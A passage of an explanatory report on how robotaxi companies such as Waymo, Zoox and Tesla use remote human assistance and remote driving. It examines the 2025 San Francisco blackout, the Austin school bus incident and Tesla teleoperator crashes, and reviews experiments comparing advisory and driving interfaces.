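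During the San Francisco blackout, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that each had asked a 30-second question every two minutes. They would have sent about 415 questions a minute, which would have taken about 207 people to answer. Seventy people could have answered only a third of those questions, even if they ignored every other city. Each car would have waited nearly four minutes in the queue and received an answer about every six minutes.

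### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo began detecting dark traffic lights at about noon. Its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and for several hours they had no notable trouble. At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power.

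In some cases, though, a car at a dark signal asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing on 30 January, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that these cars "wait until their requests are addressed", which usually happens promptly. At about 5 PM the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at the junctions, adding to already disorderly traffic. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and worked faster to park its cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in limited areas still without power.

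Between noon and 11 PM, the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The commission counts a stop of this length if the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve it in the others. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that confuses stops with cars. The area had 829 cars, which stopped about twice each on average.

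Waymo says that not all of the stops in the total were related to dark signals. Some cars may have been waiting behind other vehicles, at a congested merge, or because another driver was behaving erratically, and the retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic. The company also says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed the help it received.

These are good reasons not to blame remote assistance for all 1,593 stops, but they don't show how many it did cause. Waymo could estimate that from its own request logs. The count also depends heavily on how "immobilised" is defined. California's vehicle regulator adopted a definition in April 2026 that covers only cars somebody has to retrieve or drive away, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle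 Regulations* (2026). That definition would exclude more than 96 percent of the stops, including long waits for an answer.

The number of stops also does not measure their consequences. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how long its stationary cars had blocked traffic.

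Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. First responders moved two of the cars blocking the road themselves.

### Why the queue grew

The real load was far lighter than in the invented example. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, an average of eight or nine per car. Even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, 70 people could have handled them all in 50 minutes, and they had most of a day. The trouble must have come from requests arriving together, from answers that took much longer than 30 seconds, or from a smaller team than Waymo had in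 February.

Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He suggested that the power cut might have disabled the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected the staff's recommendations, but he called these ideas speculation. He also suggested that a company with too few assistants can make the delays much worse by sorting and assigning requests badly, which fits Waymo's account better.

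Smith noticed in the images that some robotaxis were blocking others. In a line of six cars, none can move until the front car gets an answer. A system that treats each car separately may answer the five cars behind it first, and those answers may be out of date by the time the front car moves. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same pattern, saying that if the first car in a long line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

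Koopman, the critic of the industry's vocabulary, told Fortune (2025) that the jams looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. Keeping the service running for almost an hour after the surge began was a management failure, but the software also contributed, because Waymo had designed it to wait for confirmation at signals it could usually handle. The company says it introduced these checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

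The blackout also qualifies the claim that advice leaves the car in charge. Some of Waymo's cars would not move until a person answered them, so a slow reply kept them stopped in the road. In Smith's view, if a car waiting for help pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably a better classification than Level 4.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there receive that information. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company also added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about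 dead signals, so it can react sooner.

Sending one message to the whole fleet is a better remedy than hiring more people for an emergency that may come once a year, because it replaces hundreds of separate answers. The message is still advice, since each car assesses the traffic at the junction for itself. But a mistaken message would also reach hundreds of cars, and the remedy only helps with the kind of emergency that Waymo has already thought of.

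Zoox describes a more general safeguard. It monitors how busy its tacticians are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, moves sessions to another centre, or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis works whatever causes the overload, because it lowers the demand for help when staff can't provide more. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but it has to do so early because the cars already on the road still need to get out of the way.

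Remote driving would have helped only a little. With Tesla's tool, operators could have moved some of the cars that people had to retrieve on foot, perhaps including those that obstructed fire crews. But each operator could have driven only one car at a time while the queue of questions kept growing, and the tool would not have worked where the mobile network had failed.

### The jams of 4 July 2026

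Waymo's cars caused trouble in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the holiday fireworks. Dozens became stranded in traffic in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed a tow. KQED counted more than 30 stuck in the show's only parking area, blocking it for hours.

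Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, he wrote, they had stopped in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion, and that its roadside team had worked with the authorities to clear the cars.

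Neither explanation includes a backlog of questions, so there is no good evidence that remote assistance played the same part as in December. It may have contributed, since cars that meet unexpected closures are likely to ask for help. But even an instant answer would not have helped the cars with flat batteries.

Direct control by people on the scene may have failed as well. A 2024 California law provides for emergency officials to move a driverless car or cause it to move. Lurie cited reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" during the jams, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He asked the state to require a working override, and proof from companies that their cars can handle large events before deploying them there. Waymo's fix for blackouts would not meet the demand about large events,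 because knowing that the traffic lights are out doesn't help a car get through a crowd or around a closed road.

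## What has gone wrong when remote humans advised cars or drove them?

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for people to answer them. About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer and illegally passed a school bus that was picking up children. Tesla's remote operators, who may drive the cars themselves, have hit a fence, a construction barricade and a tree stump. These incidents did little damage, but they are some of the best public evidence of how remote advice and remote driving fail.

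### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The most detailed account of the Austin incident is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

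An empty Waymo car, coming the other way on the same undivided road, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

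The software correctly stopped the car when other drivers did not stop, and it asked the remote agent the right question. The agent gave a false answer, and the car broke the law immediately after receiving it. This sequence is well established, but the reasons for it are not.

### What investigators have not explained

The NTSB has not said what the agent saw. Waymo's agents normally get live video, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus that faced the Waymo car. But the first three cars to pass drove between the bus and the Waymo car, so traffic may have briefly blocked the view. The agent may also have seen the arms and pressed the wrong button.

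The wording of the question could also have contributed. It combined two points, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who mistook the red lights for ordinary hazard lights would therefore have answered "No", as would one who didn't recognise the vehicle as a school bus. Two separate questions would at least have shown which mistake the agent made.

It seems unlikely that the agent's reply resulted from the lack of an American driving licence or from a slow connection that delivered outdated video, two possibilities raised by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The agent was in Michigan, and the licensing gap that the office found at Waymo concerns its overseas staff. Four cars passed the stopped bus between the Waymo car's arrival and the agent's reply, so the video would have had to be many seconds late to show the bus before its arms extended.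 Waymo's delays are usually a fraction of a second.

Markey's office also asked a much more useful question: why did the car follow unsafe guidance? The software may have replaced its own estimate with the agent's answer. It may have weighed the two and decided based on the agent's answer, or it may never have detected the stop arms reliably. Each explanation would need a different repair. Retraining the agent would help with future buses in all three cases, but the car would remain just as vulnerable to another agent's mistake.

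In the Austin incident, the car kept going even though the stop arms contradicted the remote human's answer the whole time it was passing. This suggests that the answer worked as a command rather than as advice for that one decision, although nobody outside the investigation can be sure without knowing what the software had detected.

NTSB had already listed a second Austin incident, on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. There is no public account of a remote agent's part in either. In November 2026 the board was still investigating and had not announced a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.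 The board can only recommend changes.

### The promise to reject dangerous advice

Waymo and the six other companies that Markey questioned all gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances, and it does, but the companies did not all promise the same thing.

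Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject RA suggestions if it deems it appropriate", where RA means remote assistance. One failure to reject bad advice doesn't make that statement false, but it does show that the ability is of little use when the software has no information indicating that the advice is wrong.

Zoox went further, writing that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". The company was discussing outdated video, and the promise is believable for that problem. If a remote worker sees an empty road but a pedestrian has since stepped into it, the car should rely on its current sensor data instead. The promise is much harder to believe when the software has asked a person to identify something it can't identify itself.

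The Austin case also shows that a remote agent's answer can be dangerous even when the car's path is clear. The lane past the bus presumably was clear, so a check for collisions would have approved the manoeuvre. The answer was dangerous because it let the car pass when the law required it to wait. The law requires this because a child may run out from behind the bus too late for the car to brake, however good its sensors are. A company can therefore truthfully say that its software rejects any path that leads into an obstacle, even if its cars pass stopped school buses when a remote agent tells them they can.

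Koopman attributes the earlier red-light case, in January 2024, to a remote operator's incorrect command. His account carries less weight than the NTSB's reconstruction because it doesn't come from an official investigation and has no comparable record of the car's query and the person's reply. But both cases involved a signal, a red light or a stop arm, that prohibits movement through space that may be empty. If Koopman's account is right, Waymo had evidence two years before Austin that a remote operator's mistake could send a car past a stop signal.

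### The earlier school bus violations had another cause

By January 2026, Waymo had already recalled its software because cars were passing school buses. Waymo's explanation of those earlier violations involves no remote human, so the January incident may not be another example of the same fault.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating on 17 October 2025, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and paused. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

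Waymo filed its explanation on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

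Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, without workshop visits. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It said the sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions had remained "fully functional" while the cars drove past the buses, but accepted in the same filing that passing a stopped bus may be riskier than waiting.

The violations continued after Waymo said it had changed the software, and Austin's school district reported five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating when children were going to and from school. In an e-mail titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether the company would comply, but Waymo refused to stop. If it had agreed, its car would probably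 not have been on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a school morning, and no one in Michigan would have had to answer its question.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

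The 12 January incident suggests that the fix could have worked as intended without preventing every violation. The update stops a car from driving on to get out of a bus's way, but it doesn't help when a car waits correctly, asks a person and is told that the bus is no reason to stop. There is no public count of how many of the later violations followed a remote answer. NHTSA would need that number to judge whether the problem lies only in Waymo's software or also in its remote assistance.

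### Tesla's operators hit things at low speed

Tesla kept the descriptions in its crash reports confidential until May 2026, when it published them for 17 incidents. O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, was the first to report that remote operators had been driving in two of them. A third such crash followed in Houston that month, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes all three.

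| When and where | Why the operator stepped in | What the car hit | Speed | Who was aboard | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | Safety monitor, no passengers | Minor, to the monitor |
| January 2026, Austin | The monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph | Safety monitor, no passengers | None reported |
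| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | Not stated | None |

All three speeds were within Tesla's limit for remote driving, which probably reduced the damage. The July crash shows that people can still be hurt within that limit. In that crash, the operator took control, accelerated and turned left before the car climbed the kerb.

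News reports disagree about where the safety monitors in Austin were sitting. O'Kane and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* put them behind the wheel, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts them in the passenger seats. This matters because a monitor with a brake pedal might have been able to stop the car. If the monitors had one, both a person in the car and the software failed to stop the operator's commands.

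The remote operator in the Houston crash steered the car up a slope, which counts as driving under SAE International's definitions, whatever the operator's job title. Tesla's wording makes this sound like advice. It describes the automated system as "supported remotely" and calls the person a "remote assistance operator". But Tesla listed the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which it had not done in any earlier report.

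Two more cases appeared in later filings. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five crashes under remote operators by October. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog analysis of the federal data, found the same five a month later. Tesla's descriptions of four of the crashes show that the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Tesla gave no reason for the takeover in the fifth.

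### What the car can still do after a human mistake

After the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer, the Waymo car was still driving itself and could brake if a child ran out. Passing the bus was wrong, but the agent's mistake could have hurt someone only if something else had also failed or a child had appeared too late for the car to stop.

Tesla's operators had less protection from their own mistakes. A robotaxi's cameras should be able to detect a metal fence or a construction barricade, so software that blocks dangerous commands could have stopped the car. Tesla has not explained whether its software checks for obstacles while a person is driving remotely. In July and January, either it did not check or the check failed to prevent the collision. The Houston collision is weaker evidence, because the software and a driver in the car might also have missed a hidden stump.

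This is an advantage of advising a car, but a working driving system also carries out bad advice smoothly. The Waymo car passed the bus on a road with a 35 mph limit, and its driving would not have alerted anyone to the error. The agent may already have moved on to another car's request, whereas a remote driver would have had to keep watching and could have noticed the stop arms while passing and braked. Tesla's operators had that chance and still crashed, perhaps because a few seconds of video are a poor substitute for sitting in the car.

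The Tesla cases caused more physical damage, since the Waymo car touched nothing, but the Waymo incident in Austin could have ended worse. A car that hits a barricade at 9 mph will usually just dent itself, while a car that passes a loading school bus may hit a child. The few known cases suggest that remote drivers tend to hit objects and that remote advisers tend to approve prohibited maneuvers. That pattern makes sense given what the software can check, though it could easily change with more cases.

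### Why nobody can calculate which is safer

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. The same would be true of any company's crash reports, because they leave out takeovers that end without a collision, so they can't show how often remote takeovers lead to one.

Tesla has not published how often its remote operators drive its cars, so the risk of remote driving is unknown. Five crashes in 500 takeovers would be an alarming rate of one in a hundred, but in 50,000 takeovers the rate would be one in ten thousand. The Houston crash provides very little evidence of how often Tesla's cars need rescuing or how badly the rescues go, because it was a single case and Tesla had only three active cars in the city at the time. Electrek treats the crash as a sign of both, though it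 acknowledges that nobody can calculate a rate.

Remote operators were driving in about 12 percent of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead has counted since July 2025. They almost certainly drove far less than 12 percent of the miles, because they step in mainly when a car is stuck and have to drive slowly. Their crash rate per mile is therefore probably much higher than the software's.

Even that would not show that remote operators drive worse than the software, because they take over at dead ends and blocked lanes, where there is more to hit and where the software has often already failed to get through. It would be more useful to compare remote driving with other ways of freeing the same stuck cars, such as sending an employee to drive them out or suggesting a path that the car must check for itself. No company has published figures for that comparison.

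Comparing Tesla with Waymo is harder still. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. By the end of September 2026, Tesla's fully driverless fleet had driven nearly that distance in total, according to Motorhead. Waymo's agents have probably answered far more questions than Tesla's operators have made remote drives, but neither company gives a number. Without those numbers, Tesla's five crashes and Waymo's two known wrong answers don't show which approach is safer.

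The count of two wrong answers is also probably much less complete than the count of five crashes. American companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but the Austin car didn't crash. Motorhead found no mention of a remote person driving during a crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, as expected, since their staff don't drive the cars. The reports don't rule out crashes that followed bad advice, because the software would have been driving in those.

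The Austin violation became known because the bus had cameras that record passing cars. Koopman points out that most of the known cases come from Austin for this reason, while cases in Atlanta are found only if someone happens to see them. The bus cameras record only that a car went past, and it took a federal investigation to reveal that a person had told this car there was no school bus with active signals. Without the investigation, the incident would have looked like the ones Waymo blamed on its software. A wrong answer about a closed lane or a "no turn" sign would usually leave no public trace.

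Official data can also hide remote driving. Tesla left the remote operator out of the driver field in two of its five reports, according to Motorhead, and recorded the automated system as engaged in all five. A search of the driver field would find only three cases, and the written descriptions that reveal the other two were secret until May 2026.

There is no agreed total even for the school bus violations, which several public bodies have tried to count. The Austin district had documented 19 violations by late November 2025. Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the software fault, and NHTSA's 2026 filing lists eight citations from the district, with the overall total kept confidential, as Bot Mutiny reports. The counts differ partly because some violations don't lead to citations and the citations don't all have the same cause.

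Without agreed counts, people can reach opposite conclusions about the same cars. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made the cars better than humans in these situations. The claims cover different periods, so they could both be right, but neither comes with enough data for an outsider to check. The human standard is also not very high. On 12 January, for example, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

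Waymo could fairly easily measure how often its remote advisers give wrong answers. The correct answer to "is this a school bus with active signals?" is usually obvious to anyone who reviews the recording without time pressure. Reviewers could check a random sample of answers each month, and the company could publish how many were wrong and how many of those the car acted on. Tesla could likewise publish the number and length of its remote drives, including those that ended without damage.

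## What do teleoperation experiments show about the two designs?

Crash reports can't show whether it is safer to advise a car or to drive it remotely, because companies don't publish how often their staff do either. Researchers can compare the two experimentally by giving the same stuck car to people using each design and recording every attempt, including those that end without damage, but they have rarely done so. Experiments provide good evidence that delay makes remote driving worse, some evidence that people find it easier to choose among a machine's proposals than to draw a path for it, and very little evidence about how often people give a machine a dangerous answer.

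### Move and wait

The oldest finding comes from an experiment with a robot arm in Ferrell (1965), *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, which put a delay between the operator's controls and the mechanical hand that copied the operator's movements. Most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy that Ferrell called "move-and-wait", in which they made a movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one. The strategy worked, and operators followed it so regularly that Ferrell could accurately predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one.

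The prediction is possible because the operator spends most of the extra time waiting. The operator makes each movement "open loop", meaning without seeing its effect, and then waits to see the result. Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without delay, and the operator splits it into eight open-loop movements. With the Moon's delay of two and a half seconds, the eight waits add 20 seconds, so the task takes twice as long. Delicate work takes even longer because the operator risks only short movements and so has to wait more often.

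Moving and waiting preserves accuracy only if the task allows the operator to wait. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, tested this with a path-tracking task. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, participants began to move and wait, which took longer but kept them accurate. The researchers then set a pace and a time limit to prevent waiting. Errors kept growing as the delay increased, and some participants could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

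Driving in traffic is much more like the paced task, because a remote driver can't stop every few metres to see what has happened without obstructing other vehicles. To keep moving, the driver has to act on a delayed picture.

Giving the machine a goal solves this by keeping steering corrections off the network. Steering is a fast loop in which the driver sees where the car is heading, corrects it and looks again. In remote driving, every correction has to wait for the picture to arrive and the command to travel back. If the person instead sends "go around the van on the left", the car runs the loop itself and the delay occurs once per goal. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) discussed this approach, called supervisory control, in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* for manipulators on the Moon, where the operator also couldn't observe the surroundings directly.

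A preliminary evaluation with the same main title, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, compared the two designs for a remote manipulator. Supervisory control led to shorter completion times than manual control, and people preferred it. This is encouraging for advice, but the evidence comes from a robot arm in a laboratory, which doesn't have to respond to other road users as an autonomous vehicle does.

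### Delay at the steering wheel

At 30 mph, a car travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, three times as far as at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. If a remote driver's video were delayed by that long, the car would already be about 4 metres closer to a pedestrian than it looked when the driver saw them step out. The car would travel further while the driver reacted and the brake command reached it.

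In *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions*, 72 people drove a simulated vehicle with delays of 50, 150 or 250 milliseconds. They followed another car around a curve, responded when it braked suddenly, and then drove on a motorway. On the curve, their speed and their distance from the car ahead varied more with a 250-millisecond delay, but not with a 150-millisecond delay.

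In a smaller simulator experiment with 28 people, a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen driving. Participants also became less confident in remote driving during the study. A varying delay did not consistently make their driving worse, although one might expect it to be harder to get used to.

Researchers don't agree on how much delay is acceptable. Some regard anything above 170 milliseconds as harmful, while others accept 500 milliseconds for simple tasks at low speed. Much of this disagreement is probably because they tested different tasks. At 2 mph, a car moves only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, so delay alone is a poor explanation for why the Tesla hit a tree stump at that speed.

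These results are a good reason to avoid remote driving in fast traffic. They are weaker evidence about whether to steer or advise a car that has stopped on a dead-end road, where even a remote driver with a slow connection has time to move the car a little and wait to see the result.

### Steering through a construction site or drawing a path

*Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) compared two ways of moving a real car past the same obstacle. The car, a driverless taxi, carried passengers around a 1.1-kilometre test track in Germany until it reached an improvised construction site and sent a request for help. An experienced operator in another building then had to get it to a point about 60 metres away.

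The operator did this seven times with a steering wheel and pedals, and then seven times by clicking points on a screen. In the second method, software joined the points into a smooth path and set a speed for each part. The car checked the path, the operator approved it, and the car followed it while the operator watched, ready to press an emergency stop.

Steering took 56.7 seconds on average. Drawing a path took 72.6 seconds, including 21.4 seconds of planning before the car moved. The drive itself took 51.2 seconds, about 10 percent less than when the operator steered, even though the drawn paths were longer and stayed further from obstacles. The operator could have steered at up to 36 km/h but rarely went above 5 km/h.

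These times exclude the switch from automated driving to remote operation, which took 35.7 seconds on average. That is more than twice the 16-second difference between the two methods, so a company that wants to clear a road sooner might gain more by speeding up the switch than by choosing the faster method.

The test involved only one operator, who did all the steering runs first. The operator had already driven the car through the site seven times before the first drawing run, which may have made planning easier. The team did not measure workload and called the test a proof of concept. The test compared two forms of remote driving, since the operator remained responsible for safety in both.

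*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) found a similar trade-off with a miniature vehicle. People preferred to enter the path and speed separately, with a mouse and keyboard or a touchscreen, but this was slower than using a steering wheel.

These results seem to conflict with one of the main arguments for advice, that it saves the human time. Tener and Lanir (2025) argue in *Guiding, not Driving* that a command such as "bypass from left" takes much less time than steering. But that command leaves the car to work out the path, while a person who draws the path still does most of the planning. Advice probably saves time only when the car can do more of the work.

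### Choosing a path is easier than drawing one

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of ways to guide a car. Its 23 participants, aged about 24 on average, had no experience of remote control. They used an ordinary monitor, mouse and keyboard to help simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane road. They either chose one of the paths the car proposed, clicked waypoints, or drew a path by dragging the mouse. One to four cars needed help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through.

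Nobody steered a car in this experiment, because Colley and colleagues left out direct remote driving. They pointed to its limitations, citing a 2021 report by Cummings and colleagues that considered it unsafe to make a remote person take over a fast-moving car within seconds. On that view, takeovers are safe only after the car has pulled over or below 10 mph, which is also Tesla's speed cap for remote driving. The experiment also had no network delay. The cars braked and avoided collisions by themselves in all three conditions, so even the drawn paths were closer to advice than in the test on the German track.

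| Measure | Choosing a path | Clicking waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Workload on a 20-point scale | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Participants' preference | First | Second | Third |

Participants also missed the most requests when drawing, and the gap became much wider with four cars. Averaged across the three methods, workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

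Choosing a path had two advantages in this set-up. At least one good path was always available, which Colley and colleagues acknowledge may not be true on a real road. Choosing also required less input. At the default zoom, a participant needed at least three choices to get a car through, compared with seven waypoint inputs or ten drawn ones. Zooming out could reduce these numbers, but drawing was still more work.

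Colley and colleagues suggest that one person could handle one to three requests at once, and that two may be ideal because satisfaction was highest with two. The claim about satisfaction appears to be a mistake, because lower scores on their scale are better, and participants gave two requests a score of 0.47 and a single request −0.86. The same mistake appears in the abstract, which reports lower satisfaction with choosing a path, although that had the best score. Workload was also lowest with a single request, so the results favour giving each person one car at a time when there are enough staff.

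A newer experiment found a much smaller difference between choosing and drawing. In *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, Nick, Lamesic and Deml (2026) tested both methods with 35 people, mostly students, using footage and other material from real driving. One method took 16.9 seconds on average and the other 20.2. The workload scores were almost identical, at 47.4 and 46.8 out of 100, and usability did not differ significantly. The large gap in ROADS may therefore be due in large part to its long route and simultaneous requests.

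In both experiments, the car carried out the plan under every method, so the results can't show whether a company's advisers should be driving instead. They can help the company design a better screen for those advisers.

### Letting the car propose to break a rule

People can only choose a path if the car can find one, and cars often get stuck because every way forward breaks one of their rules. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, designed software for this problem. When a car is stuck, the software temporarily treats some forbidden areas as drivable, such as a parking area, a pavement or the far side of a solid line. It then looks for routes and scores each section of road as follows:

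cost = (w₁ × distance) + (w₂ ÷ preference)

The designers set the two weights, w₁ and w₂, and give each kind of exception a preference value. A bus driveway has a higher value than a pavement, so the software proposes driving on the pavement only if the alternatives are much longer or don't exist. It usually sends the operator up to three paths, each labelled with the rules it would break, and highlights the one it ranks best.

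The operator decides whether breaking a rule is justified and takes responsibility for the legality of that decision. The car remains responsible for driving and safety, and can stop and ask the operator again. This split would suit a car stuck behind a badly parked van. It would be riskier behind a stopped school bus, because a clear path doesn't make passing safe.

Majstorović and Diermeyer tested the software in simple simulated scenes without participants and showed that it can produce usable paths. It could plausibly make operators faster and less stressed, since people in ROADS liked choosing, but testing this would require an experiment with people.

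### What eight experts expected

In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier comparisons of the six designs for remote help. All the comparisons they found were with direct control, in which the operator steers without correction from the car. Shared control, which lets the car correct the operator's steering, reduced collisions in some of these studies. Only one study compared direct control with a form of remote assistance, and its operators had a lower mental load when they corrected what the car perceived than when they drove.

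Brecht and colleagues invited eight experts from universities and companies to a workshop in Munich. The experts watched simulated videos of five situations in which a car was stuck, and rated how each design would perform. They then ranked the designs for each situation, with 1 as the best.

| Situation | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Interactive path planning | Perception modification |
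|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that isn't there | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocked lane with a solid centre line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Left turn through busy traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The experts preferred advice when the problem was static and easy to see. Correcting the car's perception was their first choice when the car detected an object that wasn't there, but half of them thought it could not solve the left turn, because the car had perceived the traffic correctly and failed to use a gap. They most wanted remote driving for that turn, since the traffic kept changing and a person could respond to it. However, delay would also matter most there, making the turn one of the hardest situations to drive remotely.

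Shared control ranked last when the car detected an object that wasn't there. Its collision avoidance could react to the false object, as the car's own driving system did, and stop the operator from driving through it. Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend letting the operator overrule the car's perception, but this would also remove the protection if the object were real.

The experts ranked shared control first overall, with interactive path planning and perception modification tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining all three, using advice where it works and shared control for the rest. This makes sense if cars get stuck in many different ways, and it means a company with only one design should expect some problems it can't solve well.

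The experts expected all three advisory designs to beat all three driving designs in limiting the harm from human mistakes, because a less involved operator can do less damage. That reasoning is convincing for a slip at the steering wheel, but much less so for a wrong answer about the car's surroundings. The agent in the Austin school bus case was barely involved, yet a one-word answer sent the car past the bus.

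The workshop involved no driving, and the experts saw only schematic descriptions of the designs. Their rankings also depend on assumptions about equipment. They marked down trajectory guidance partly because they assumed it had no collision avoidance, whereas the cars in ROADS avoided collisions by themselves.

### Feeling in control

The experts ranked direct control first for "controllability", meaning how well an operator can judge a dangerous situation and take the right action. They ranked it last on the other four measures: completion time, mental demand, risk from human mistakes and robustness to network problems.

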